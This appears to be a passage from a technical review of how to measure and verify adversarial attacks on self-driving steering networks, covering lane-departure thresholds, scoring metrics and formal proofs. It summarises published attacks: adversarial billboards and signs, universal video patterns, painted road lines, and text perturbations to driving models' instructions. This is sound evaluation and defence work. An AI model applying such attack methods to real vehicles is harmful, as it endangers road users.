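### Why the thresholds differ more than twentyfold

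The table applies both formulas to each group's distance and time, using a speed of 20 mph and a wheelbase of 3.005 m throughout. Sato and colleagues require the car to reach the edge of the lane within 2.5 s but set no threshold in degrees, so their rows show the smallest constant steering error that would meet that requirement.

| Distance and time | Error treated as heading | Error at the road wheels, bicycle model |
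|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: 1 m in 0.33 s | **19.8°** | 35° |
| Ghalan and colleagues: 0.668 m in 1.85 s | 2.3° | **0.84°** |
| Sato and colleagues, highway: 0.735 m in 2.5 s | 1.9° | 0.51° |
| Sato and colleagues, local road: 0.285 m in 2.5 s | 0.7° | 0.20° |

The published thresholds, in bold, differ by a factor of almost 24, and the assumed duration accounts for the largest part of the gap. Reducing the distance from 1 m to 0.668 m lowers the threshold from 19.8° to 13.1°. Extending the duration from 0.33 s to 1.85 s then lowers it to 2.3°, and switching to the bicycle model lowers it to 0.84°.

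For small angles, the bicycle model's displacement divided by the heading formula's is vT/(2L). The two agree when the car travels exactly two wheelbases during the error, which takes 0.67 s at 20 mph. The heading formula overstates the displacement for shorter errors, because the car has had little time to turn, and understates it for longer ones, because the car keeps turning.

The last two rows need some caution because an error of 0.20° takes a car out of a narrow lane in 2.5 s only if nothing corrects it. A lane-keeping system normally steers back when the camera shows the car off centre. The 2.5 s is a deadline for the attack, whereas Ghalan and colleagues' 1.85 s is an estimate of how long an error lasts despite such corrections.

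### How fast the steering can turn

The calculation so far assumes that the steering error reaches its full size instantly, but a real actuator needs time. OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system that Sato and colleagues attacked, lets the steering angle change by at most 0.25° every 10 ms. It processes a camera frame every 50 ms, so one bad frame can turn the steering by at most five steps, or the 1.25° mentioned earlier, however large the commanded angle.

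The bicycle model shows that Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3 mm at 45 mph is based on a 1.25° turn of the steering wheel rather than the front wheels. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, typical for a car of that class, turning the front wheels by 1.25° would shift the car sideways by 4.1 mm in 50 ms. Turning the steering wheel by the same angle, with a steering ratio of 15:1, would shift it by 0.27 mm, which matches their figure.

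The 0.3 mm is only the displacement before the next frame. If the steering takes another 50 ms to return, the car ends up pointing 0.03° away from its intended heading. It then drifts sideways by about 1 cm per second, which is still harmless, until the system corrects it.

If the bad frames continue, the steering angle keeps growing. When it grows at a constant rate r, in radians per second at the front wheels, the displacement after time t is v²rt³/(6L). For the same car at 45 mph, steering at the maximum rate gives 0.09 mm after one frame, 9 cm after ten and 73 cm after twenty. The one-frame figure is smaller than the earlier 0.27 mm because the angle now builds up during the frame. The car moves the 0.285 m available on a local road in 0.73 s. Sato and colleagues' patch took about 0.9 s on average, which is consistent with a system that steers at close to its maximum rate for most of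 that time.

A rate limit protects well against a single bad frame but poorly against a full second of bad frames. A tester learns almost nothing by comparing 90° with 10° in a single frame, because the actuator reaches neither angle within one frame.

### Persistence and sign

For an error that varies over time, the bicycle model gives

y(T) = (v²/L) · ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) · Δδ(t) dt.

The steering error at each moment adds lateral displacement in proportion to the time left in the period, because the error turns the car and the car then drifts sideways until the period ends. The next table applies this formula to four invented errors over two seconds at 20 mph. Each error peaks at 2° at the front wheels, and neither the network nor a driver corrects it.

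| Error over two seconds | Signed average | Displacement after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2° left throughout | 2° left | 1.86 m |
| 2° left for one second, then 2° right for one second | 0° | 0.93 m |
| 2° left for 0.2 s, then none | 0.2° left | 0.35 m |
| 2° left and 2° right in turn, switching every 0.2 s | 0° | 0.19 m |

The largest displacement is almost ten times the smallest, so the error's duration and sign matter as much as its peak. A test that records only the largest error, or only absolute values, can't distinguish the first row from the last.

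Ghalan and colleagues compute the signed deviation at points 1.6 s apart along the route and average these values over the lap, so left and right errors cancel. They reason that a spike which reverses within a few frames also cancels out in the car's path. The fourth row supports this, but the second does not. In the second row the average is zero, yet the car has moved 0.93 m, which is more than its 0.668 m of room. Over a whole lap, a long error to the left in one bend could likewise cancel a long error to the right in another, although the car would leave its lane in both.

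A safer measure applies the formula to every stretch of T seconds and keeps the largest displacement. It requires the signed deviation and timestamp of every frame, as well as the speed. On recorded video the result is still an estimate, because the frames don't show what the camera would have seen from the car's new position.

### Legal limits on acceleration and jerk

UN Regulation 171, available on EUR-Lex, limits how sharply a driver-assistance system may steer. It covers systems that control steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer states the maximum sideways acceleration at which the system keeps the vehicle in its lane, and for cars this value may not exceed 3 m/s². The *lateral jerk*, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ when averaged over any half second. ISO 11270, an international standard for lane-keeping assistance,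 has the same two figures, according to iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*.

The amended version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) keeps both limits but allows acceleration to reach 3.3 m/s² for up to two seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party has since adopted a draft of further amendments.

These limits allow a far smaller steering angle at high speed than at low speed. With the Tesla's wheelbase, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to 6.5° at the front wheels at 20 mph, 1.3° at 45 mph and 0.6° at 65 mph. A system that enforces the limits would not carry out a 19.8° road-wheel command at 20 mph. A fixed cap on steering rate can't enforce the jerk limit at every speed. Assuming a 15:1 steering ratio, OpenPilot's 0.25° per 10 ms produces a jerk of about 4.4 m/s³ at 45 mph but 9.1 m/s³ at 65 mph.

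A car can still leave its lane quickly while staying within the limits. Suppose its sideways acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², which takes 0.6 s, then stays there. Starting from straight, centred driving, the car moves sideways 0.285 m in 0.70 s, 0.668 m in 0.94 s and 0.735 m in 0.98 s, whatever its speed. OpenPilot's *Safety* documentation gives a similar figure of 0.9 s of maximum actuation for a one-metre deviation under the ISO limits.

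### Whether the driver can correct the error in time

UN Regulation 171 also requires that the driver can control the consequences of a system failure, given a realistic reaction time. The 2025 version adds that when the system does not ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, manufacturers may not assume a reaction time below one second unless they demonstrate that other measures keep the car controllable.

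Sato and colleagues take their 2.5 s driver reaction time from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 s to act. They chose it over the 3 s used in British guidance to avoid overstating their attack. Both figures are for braking. Sato and colleagues argue that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake. This is plausible, but it relies on an analogy rather than measurements of steering.

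*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured steering in a simulator. The automated car drove round a bend with a radius of 80 m and, without warning, began to turn too much or too little by a constant amount. This is the same kind of fault as the constant steering error in the bicycle model. The driver had to notice it, pull a paddle behind the wheel and steer.

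Drivers reacted sooner to more severe faults. Their average reaction time rose by about 0.64 s for each additional second the car would have taken to leave the road on its own. The fitted line gives an average reaction time of 1.3 s when the car would leave the road in 2.5 s, and 2.9 s when it would leave in 5 s. A single fixed reaction time is therefore too long for abrupt errors and too short for gentle ones. A task that required drivers to listen for letters cut their remaining margin by about 0.1 s and made their steering corrections about 12% smaller.

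Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of the trials. But they expected a fault because one occurred in every trial, and the simulator treated the car as a point with no width. Mole and colleagues predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures because reaction times vary so much, even for the same person.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) reports a much worse outcome from a simulator study, in which none of the 32 drivers stayed in the lane when the assistance system reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reaction time was 1.18 to 1.74 s, including the time they needed to get their hands back on the wheel. By the calculation above, a car steering as hard as the legal limits allow moves 1.2 m sideways in 1.18 s and 3.2 m in 1.74 s, so it crosses the line before the driver begins to steer.

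Even with the much smaller error of 0.84° at 20 mph, a driver who has reacted still needs time to stop the drift. After 1.74 s the car has moved 0.59 m and is drifting at 0.68 m/s, which leaves about a tenth of a second to stop it. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, drivers took another 0.64 s on average to reach their largest steering angle. With the reaction times from the other study, the total is roughly 1.8 to 2.4 s. A tester who derives T from human reactions should include this second delay, which makes the tolerance in degrees smaller.

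## Score severity and frequency on recorded frames

An open-loop test on a recorded drive produces one steering deviation per frame, often hundreds or thousands. The tester must summarize them in a few scores for how large the deviations are and how often they exceed the threshold. Two reasonable scores can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

### The procedure

1. Choose the drives and decide where each recording starts and stops. Do this before computing any perturbation, and set aside some frames that play no part in computing it.
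2. Run the network on the unaltered frames. Store each output f(xᵢ) with its timestamp and the vehicle's speed.
3. Run the same network on the altered copies and store f(xᵢ′).
4. Subtract, keeping the sign: eᵢ = f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ).
5. Compute the mean and maximum of |eᵢ|, the exceedance rate at the chosen threshold, and the exceedance curve.

For N frames, the exceedance rate at a threshold t is

S(t) = (number of frames with |eᵢ| > t) / N,

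and the exceedance curve is S(t) plotted against t. Suppose three frames deviate by 1°, 2° and 6°. The curve stays at 100% up to 1°, at 67% up to 2° and at 33% up to 6°, where it drops to zero. It reaches zero at the maximum deviation, and the area under it is the mean absolute deviation, here 3°. A reader who has the curve can therefore work out the other three figures, though not the order in which the deviations occurred.

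A test should record the command that reaches the steering, which may differ from what the network predicts. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests in the CARLA driving simulator in which adversarial patches changed a network's predicted direction but not the steering command. Rules outside the network, some based on GPS, had overridden the prediction. With two of the driving agents, the car stayed in its lane even when the researchers replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn. A test that scored only the predicted direction would have reported a severe failure.

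### Strength and possibility

Zhou and colleagues proposed two metrics for their adversarial billboard, meant to capture the "strength" and "possibility" of an attack. They define both over the set of all frames that a passing car might record:

M₀ = average of f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)

M₁ = share of frames with f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) > t

M₀, the mean angle error, measures severity, and M₁ measures how often the error exceeds a single threshold. Nobody can record every possible frame, so both describe only the frames that the team happened to record.

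For the physical test, the researchers put a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight lane. They filmed the billboard displaying plain colours from a car moving at 10 mph, computed the adversarial pattern from those videos, then printed the pattern and pasted it on the billboard. They then drove past at 20 mph, with a person steering, and ran a DAVE-2 network on the new video.

A printed billboard is physically in the scene, so these frames have no unaltered copies. The baseline has to come from another drive or from assuming that the correct output is straight ahead. The choice matters little here, because the network steered almost straight past a white billboard.

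The table gives the results for patterns designed to steer the car left or right. It omits the minus signs that the paper uses for right. The expected error is the mean error when the team digitally inserted the pattern into the earlier videos. M₁ uses the 19.8° threshold from their one-metre calculation.

| Test | Expected mean error | Measured mean error | M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
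| Sunny, right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

Dusk left is the worst case by both mean error and M₁. Sunny right ranks second and sunny left fourth by mean error, but by M₁ the two trade places.

In the sunny left test, the 32% of frames above the threshold contribute at least 0.32 × 19.8° = 6.3° to the mean of 8.88°, so the remaining frames average at most 3.7°. The network steered almost normally for most of the drive and very badly for the rest, probably near the end, since the errors grew as the billboard filled more of the image. In the sunny right test, the frames above the threshold may contribute as little as 3.8° to the mean, and the others may average up to 14.5°. That looks like a long, moderate error, mostly just under the threshold.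 It is probably the more dangerous of the two, because an error that starts early has more time to carry the car sideways, but M₁ ranks it lower.

The printed billboards produced 32% to 77% of the expected error. In four of the six cases, the measured error was more than 40% below the expected error, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as only slightly smaller in many cases. Printing, lighting and speed all changed between the two measurements, so the drop has several possible causes. Even so, a score computed on the frames used to create the perturbation is likely to be too high for new frames.

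The formulas also need a correction for direction. Left is positive on the paper's scale, so M₁ as printed would always be 0% for a billboard that steers the car right. The team reports 19% and 26% for two such billboards, so they must have reversed or dropped the sign.

### Nine hundred frames from six drives

Of the 900 frames, 268 (30%) were above the threshold. If each of the six drives supplied 150 frames, the percentages in the table give 266, which is close enough to suggest an equal split. In that case, about 150 of the frames above the threshold come from one drive at dusk, and the rate without that drive is 16%.

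The 900 frames come from six drives, and neighbouring frames are so alike that the sample is closer to six independent observations than to 900. Any confidence interval must account for this. Data from a seventh drive would have been more informative than another 150 frames from the same six.

The rate also depends on where the recording begins. Zhou and colleagues started about 100 feet from the billboard. Starting at 200 feet, where the billboard looks much smaller, would have given them about twice as many frames. If none of the extra frames had exceeded the threshold, the rate for sunny left would have dropped from 32% to 16% for the same attack.

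### An exceedance curve from published data

A single exceedance rate can't show how close the other frames came to the threshold. The dusk right test had a rate of 0% and a mean error of 8.45°. Its errors may have stayed near 8° throughout or reached 19° for part of the drive.

In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) published the error in every frame, which is enough to draw the whole curve. Their method trains an image generator to produce a roadside sign that looks like the original to a person but misleads a steering network. They printed altered versions of an Apple advertisement and a McDonald's sign, drove towards each at 20 mph, and listed the error of a DAVE-2 network in 20 frames. The exceedance rates below come from those lists.

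| Threshold | Altered Apple sign | Altered McDonald's sign | Original Apple sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 90% | 75% | 15% |
| 2° | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| 5° | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| 10° | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| 12° | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 15° | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The altered Apple sign has the larger mean absolute error, 7.2° against 4.8° for the McDonald's sign, but the McDonald's sign has the larger maximum, 19.17° against 13.63°. The two curves cross between 12° and 15°, so a tester would find the Apple sign worse with a threshold of 10° and the McDonald's sign worse with a threshold of 15°.

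In *PhysGAN*, the largest steering error over the 20 frames is 19.17°, in the last frame. The introduction describes this single-frame error as a shift in the "average steering angle". If the recording had ended one frame earlier, the maximum would have been 11.71°.

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* plotted success rate against threshold for five attacks. It chose 0.3 as the threshold partly because all five success rates begin to fall there. That fall may reflect how the attacks work, since one of them searches for a small change that moves the output to 0.3 above its clean value. In the published example, it moved the output by 0.309. The curve for such an attack shows where the attack stopped, and a higher target might have produced a much larger deviation.

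### UniAda's results at four thresholds

In *UniAda*, which they posted in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues computed one faint pattern for a whole video and added it to every frame. They scored it with

mean error = (1/N) Σ d · (m(xₙ + τ) − m(xₙ))

success rate = share of frames with d · (m(xₙ + τ) − m(xₙ)) > t

where m is the network, τ is the pattern, and d is +1 when the attacker wants the car to go right and −1 for left. In the experiments, the target was always to the right. The pattern could change each colour value by at most 2 steps in seven simulated videos and 5 steps in seven real ones, which kept it hard to see.

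| Network | Videos and budget | Mean error | Over 3.5° | Over 14° | Over 21° | Over 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | simulated, ε = 2 | 29.2° | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| CILR | simulated, ε = 2 | 25.6° | 90.5% | 75.3% | 62.2% | 45.1% |
| MotionTransformer | real, ε = 5 | 3.54° | 33.5% | 12.3% | 8.34% | 5.34% |

At 28° the first two networks look equally vulnerable, but at 14° and 21° they differ by about 14 percentage points.

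MotionTransformer's mean deviation of 3.54° describes a typical frame poorly. Two-thirds of the frames deviate by 3.5° or less, while the 5.34% that deviate by more than 28° contribute at least 1.5° of the mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can bias the mean and added the success rate for this reason.

The mean squared errors in the paper imply a typical error on clean validation data of about 0.8° for CILRS and CILR and 2.6° for MotionTransformer. The average deviation of 29.2° for CILRS is therefore far outside its normal error, while the 3.54° for MotionTransformer is only moderately larger than its normal error.

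However, MotionTransformer isn't necessarily more robust. Besides camera images, it takes optical-flow images, which show how the scene moves from one frame to the next, and the team left those unaltered. In a car, both would come from the same camera. The degrees may not be comparable either, because MotionTransformer was trained on Udacity's steering-wheel angles, while a steering command in a simulator usually refers to the front wheels. With a 15:1 steering ratio, MotionTransformer's 3.54° would be about 0.24° at the front wheels.

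The team scored each pattern on the same video they used to compute it. The results are therefore comparable to the expected errors in the billboard table, and a new drive along the same road could well give lower errors. The videos are short, between 15 and 66 frames each. Repeating every experiment five times averages out randomness in the search but doesn't test the patterns on new roads.

The tested networks date from 2019 (CILR and CILRS) and 2022 (MotionTransformer), so these percentages are weak evidence about the driving systems of 2026.

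### Signed and absolute errors

Whether a score should keep the sign of the steering angle depends on what the score is for. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for black lines that would make a car crash when painted on a simulated road. One score added up the steering angles over all frames where the lines were visible. Maximising this sum pushes the car right, and minimising it pushes the car left. Another score added up the absolute differences from the steering on a clean run, so a 5° deviation counts the same whether it is to the left or the right.

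Zhang and colleagues avoid absolute values so that errors in the unintended direction lower an attack's score. This suits measuring an attacker's control over the car, but it can understate how badly the car steers. When they tested DeepManeuver, the attack by von Stein and colleagues, on MotionTransformer, the mean error was only 0.61°, but the averages for the seven videos were 1.54°, −0.01°, 7.47°, −0.25°, −3.09°, 2.76° and −4.16°. In the four videos with negative values, the network steered left on average when the attack aimed right.

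Without their signs, the seven values average 2.75°, and the true mean absolute error may be higher because errors can also cancel within a video. UniAda appears almost six times as strong as DeepManeuver by signed error, but only 1.3 times as strong by the unsigned video averages. Leaving the lane is just as dangerous when the car goes the opposite way from what the attacker intended.

Absolute errors never cancel as signed errors do, so harmless jitter raises their mean. In *PhysGAN*, the unaltered Apple sign produced a signed mean of −0.27° and an absolute mean of 0.66°, so an absolute mean of 0.66° under attack would not be evidence of an effect. Reporting both means, alongside the same two figures for an ordinary sign or a clean drive, helps avoid mistaking jitter for an effect or overlooking deviations that cancel.

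### Squared errors and ratios

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. For the altered McDonald's sign, the last of the 20 frames accounts for 37% of the total squared error. Squared errors are also hard to picture because they are in squared degrees. The published score of 73.94 for the altered Apple sign corresponds to a root mean square error of 8.6°.

A ratio of squared errors can make a small effect look large. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* tested an attack on 100 Udacity images and divided the squared error under attack by the squared error without it. The median ratio was 2.43, a tenth of the images had a ratio above 20.88, and the largest ratio was 69. The square root of each ratio gives the growth in the error itself, which was a factor of 1.6 at the median and 8.3 at most.

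Even the factor of 8.3 describes a small steering error. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, which means that no image had an error above about 3°. The image with the ratio of 69 must therefore have had a clean error of less than 0.4°. A network that is almost exactly right on a clean frame will produce a huge ratio after a modest deviation. In the paper's example, the attack changed a command of −4.25° to −2.25°. (A caption gives the squared error there as 0.05, but the angles imply 0.014 at most.)

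A mean squared error also doesn't show how long an error lasted. Lambertenghi and colleagues scored their corruptions on 3,840 frames from a 128-second drive. The altered white balance had a score of 0.03 squared radians of steering-wheel angle. A constant error of 0.17 radians throughout the drive would give that score. So would an error of 1.07 radians, the largest recorded, on about 100 frames and none on the rest, whether those frames were scattered over the drive or came in one stretch of 3.4 seconds.

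### The maximum and the number of tries

The more frames a tester tries, the larger the maximum steering deviation is likely to be. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied each corruption at five levels to all 3,840 frames, for 19,200 trials per corruption. Of the 42 corruptions, 41 caused the steering to be off by more than about a sixth of a turn of the wheel at least once, but only 8 had an average squared error above 1.0.

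Suppose a network makes an error of that size on one frame in 10,000. If the frames were independent, a test on 100 frames would have about a 1% chance of including such an error, and a test on 19,200 would have an 85% chance. Two maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of frames. The maximum is still worth reporting because it shows that a deviation of that size can happen.

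The same problem affects success rates that allow several attempts. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, which take a text instruction as well as camera images. They scrambled words, changed capital letters or added misspellings, and left the images unchanged. In their open-loop test, an attack succeeds on a scene if any of N altered texts produces a large enough error. If each text had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would succeed on 64% of scenes and 100 attempts on 99%. Such a success rate needs to be reported with N, and it is useful to include the success rate of a single random attempt.

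*ReasonBreak*'s trajectory score is the predicted path's distance from the recorded path with the attack minus its distance without the attack, so errors the model would have made anyway don't count towards the attack.

### How long the error lasts

Teymoorianfard and colleagues point out that averaging over a whole run can understate an attack, while passing noise can make a single time step overstate it. In their closed-loop tests, they count an attack as successful only if the average excess error over at least w consecutive steps is above the threshold. The same rule works on recorded frames. The window should be about as long as an error takes to carry the car out of its lane, and the deviations should keep their signs so that errors alternating between left and right don't count as a steady pull.

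Even a simple list of the unbroken runs of frames above the threshold shows how large errors cluster, which the exceedance rate does not. With the altered Apple sign, the error exceeds 10° in seven frames (35%), all in one run at the end. With the McDonald's sign, it exceeds 10° in four frames (20%), in two runs of two.

Kong and colleagues tried to measure the effect of persistence with a real car and a metric they called time-to-curb. A person drove at 5 mph for one second per frame, turning the wheel by hand to match the error computed for the network. With the adversarial sign, the car reached the curb after 10 seconds and strayed up to 1.5 m from its straight path. It strayed up to 0.47 m with the original sign and 0.29 m with a sign covered in random noise, so a good part of the movement may come from the network's ordinary errors and the driver's approximate steering.

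The 10 seconds can't be applied to normal driving because the car holds each command for one second, in which it covers 2.2 m at 5 mph. A network that processes 30 frames per second at 20 mph would issue a new command every 0.3 m. The experiment is better evidence that the errors mostly point in the same direction than it is of how soon a car would leave the road.

### The minimum to report

These figures allow a reader to judge an open-loop result and compare it with others:

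- **Set-up:** the network and its age, the perturbation budget, and whether the angles refer to the steering wheel or the front wheels.
- **Sample:** the number of drives as well as frames, the speed and frame rate, and where each recording starts and stops. State whether the attacker used the same frames to compute the perturbation.
- **Clean performance:** the network's error against the driver's angle without any perturbation, and the deviation caused by an ordinary object in the same place, such as the original sign.
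- **Mean deviation:** signed and absolute, for each drive separately.
- **Maximum deviation:** with the number of frames and attempts behind it.
- **Exceedance curve:** or at least the exceedance rate at four thresholds, one of which comes from the lane width and speed of the intended road.
- **Duration:** the longest unbroken stretch above the threshold on one side, in seconds.

An appendix or data file should list the signed deviation and timestamp of every frame. Forty published numbers were enough to calculate the means, maxima, exceedance curves and longest runs for the two altered signs in *PhysGAN*.

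## Find the largest deviation, and bound what the search may have missed

Scores on recorded frames cover only the perturbations that a tester tried. Another perturbation within the same budget might have caused a larger error. For a frame x and a steering network f, the worst case is

W = max |f(x + d) − f(x)|, over all d in D,

where D is the set of changes that the budget allows. Nobody can try them all. With a budget of 2 steps, each of the 39,600 colour values in a 200-by-66 image has five possible settings, which makes about 10^27,679 altered images.

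Testers instead enclose W between two numbers. A search gives a lower bound L, because the network deviated by that much on an image the search tried. A proof gives an upper bound U, which the deviation cannot exceed on any image in D.

### Searching with gradients

The usual search is projected gradient descent, which Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, use to mislead models that predict the paths of other vehicles. For a steering network it works as follows:

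1. Start from the unaltered frame or from a random point in D.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each colour value on the output.
3. Change every value slightly in the direction that increases the deviation.
4. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the largest deviation found.

The search can stop at a local peak. Suppose an image has only one adjustable setting, from 0 to 1. The deviation rises to 1° at 0.2, falls to zero at 0.5 and rises again to 3° at 0.8. A search that starts at 0 stops at 1°, while one that starts at 0.6 finds 3°. With 39,600 settings nobody can plot the curve, so the tester has to look for indirect signs of a weak search:

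- Doubling the number of steps finds a clearly larger deviation.
- Restarts from random points end at very different values.
- A different loss, the quantity that the search maximises, finds more. The squared deviation, for example, has a gradient of zero at the unaltered frame, so a search that starts there never moves. Maximising the signed deviation once to the left and once to the right avoids this.
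- Random perturbations of the same size cause a larger deviation than the search did.
- A larger budget gives a smaller result. The true worst case can't behave this way, because the larger set contains the smaller one.

Even if twenty restarts agree, the result is still a lower bound, since all of them may have missed the same narrow peak.

### Proving an upper bound

Most of the networks in this work consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Interval propagation starts with a range for each network input instead of a single number, then computes the range of each unit in turn.

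*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example for an unmanned aircraft. The inputs are another aircraft's distance x, from 4 to 6, and its angle of approach y, from 1 to 5. The output is a steering angle that must not exceed 20.

1. The first hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, which lies between 11 and 27.
2. The second computes x + y, which lies between 5 and 11.
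3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
4. The output is the first unit minus the second. It lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22.

An upper bound of 22 doesn't prove that the angle stays within 20. But the network can't reach 22, because the first unit equals 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the second equals 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Interval propagation ignores that both units depend on the same x and y. Halving the range of y and treating each half separately narrows the output range to between 2 and 20, which is enough for the proof. Propagating formulas instead of ranges gives an output of x + 2y, whose exact range is 6 to 16.

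Formulas are harder to carry through a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. Take an invented steering network whose deviation, in degrees, depends on the strength s of some fog:

deviation = ReLU(4s) − ReLU(8s − 4), with s between 0 and 1.

Both ReLUs output between 0 and 4, so interval propagation puts the deviation between −4° and 4°. A tighter method bounds the second ReLU between two straight lines. Its input z = 8s − 4 lies between −4 and 4, and over that range ReLU(z) stays between z/2 and z/2 + 2. In terms of s, these lines are 4s − 2 and 4s. Subtracting them from 4s puts the deviation between 0° and 2°, which is the exact range. In a large network, each such ReLU leaves some slack in the bounds, and this slack accumulates from layer to layer.

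CROWN, the method Ghalan and colleagues used, also replaces each ReLU with a pair of lines, but chooses them by its own rule. The invented network also shows why a proof should cover the whole range of strengths. Its deviation is zero in clear weather and in full fog, but reaches 2° halfway between.

### Early proofs for DAVE-2

The first tools could decide only some questions about networks of DAVE-2's size. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tested Neurify, which combines linear bounds with repeated splitting, on a DAVE-type network with 10,276 ReLUs and ten random Udacity images. A change to an image counted as safe if it moved the steering by less than 30°. The table shows the results when every colour value could change independently.

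| Largest change per colour value | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 steps | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 steps | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 8 or 10 steps | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a change of 2 steps, the search found violations in 20% of images, but the true share could be as high as 90%.

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried a more demanding check on a full DAVE-2 network with 82,669 neurons. They allowed changes of up to 2 steps and required the output to stay within 10° of the recorded steering angle. Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours on each of ten such properties and returned "unknown" every time.

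The team then removed two layers and retrained the smaller network to imitate the original. Neurify proved all ten properties for it, in just under three hours each. The smaller network had only 1.5% fewer neurons, so depth seems to matter more than neuron count. Ghalan and colleagues also found in 2026 that deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons. Neurify's proofs for the smaller network don't apply to the original, so a developer who wants the guarantee must put the smaller network in the car.

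### Four networks on two simulated roads

Ghalan and colleagues verified steering networks on blends between a clear frame and the same view in fog, at night or under a low sun. In the CARLA simulator, they trained two networks for a highway loop and two for an urban arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned from clear weather alone and the other from all four conditions. Each was a small copy of a larger "teacher" network, which the team did not verify. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial ones have 50,944 and 101,888. The networks only steer, and a separate controller holds the car at 20 mph.

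The verification has four steps:

1. At points along the lap, render a clear frame and a degraded frame from exactly the same camera position.
2. Cut the range of strengths, from s = 0 to s = 1, into 16 pieces. For each piece, use CROWN to bound how far the steering can move from its value on the clear frame, and keep the worst result.
3. Average these signed bounds over the lap, letting each point have its own strength.
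4. Issue a certificate if the average can't exceed the tolerance in either direction. The tolerance is the 0.84° from the bicycle model.

The arterial road has 133 points, so trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10^133 combinations, whereas the calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The number of pieces matters, because with only four, one of the bounds was 7% above the tolerance.

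The team also drove three laps for each network and condition, and counted a failure if the car left its lane. The table leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition. Each distance is the farthest the car got from the lane centre, and the car has 0.67 m of room.

| Road and training | Condition | Laps | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | Pass, 0.40 m | Yes |
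| Highway, clear only | Night | Fail | No |
| Highway, clear only | Low sun | Fail | No |
| Highway, all conditions | Fog | Pass, 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway, all conditions | Night | Pass, 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway, all conditions | Low sun | Pass, 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | Fail | No |
| Arterial, clear only | Night | Fail | No |
| Arterial, clear only | Low sun | Fail | No |
| Arterial, all conditions | Fog | Pass, 0.59 m | No |
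| Arterial, all conditions | Night | Pass, 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial, all conditions | Low sun | Pass, 0.67 m | Yes |

Ten of the twelve verdicts match the laps, and no network left its lane in a condition for which it had a certificate. Three facts weaken this evidence. The team already knew six of the results, because it verified the networks trained on all conditions only after they had completed their laps. A simple rule that each network fails in any weather it wasn't trained on would have been right eleven times. All six highway verdicts match, but the team fitted the duration T on the highway.

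The last row shows a limit of the criterion, because the car used up all its room even though the network has a certificate for low sun. The certificate bounds only how far low sun moves the steering from the network's own output in clear weather, and with the same network the car already strayed 0.40 m in clear weather. A bound on the total error has to include that clear-weather error too.

The two refusals for networks that drove well were caused by patterns of fog or darkness that vary in strength. In simulated laps, the strength is the same everywhere, and the average bias of these networks stayed within the tolerance at every strength. But the team found varying patterns that pushed it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These values come from actual network outputs, so they are lower bounds on the worst case, and no tighter proof could have led to a certificate.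 To produce such a bias, the strength would have to change independently every 14 m or so, always in the way that pushes the steering to the same side. Real fog is patchy, but it would be unlikely to do this by chance.

### A worst case between two tests

On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear weather had its largest bias at intermediate strengths. The figures are multiples of the tolerance, so any figure above 1 exceeds it.

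| Condition | Bias at full strength | Largest bias at any single strength | Strength at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

A tester who checked only the clear and fully degraded images would have approved both cases. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, and note that the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

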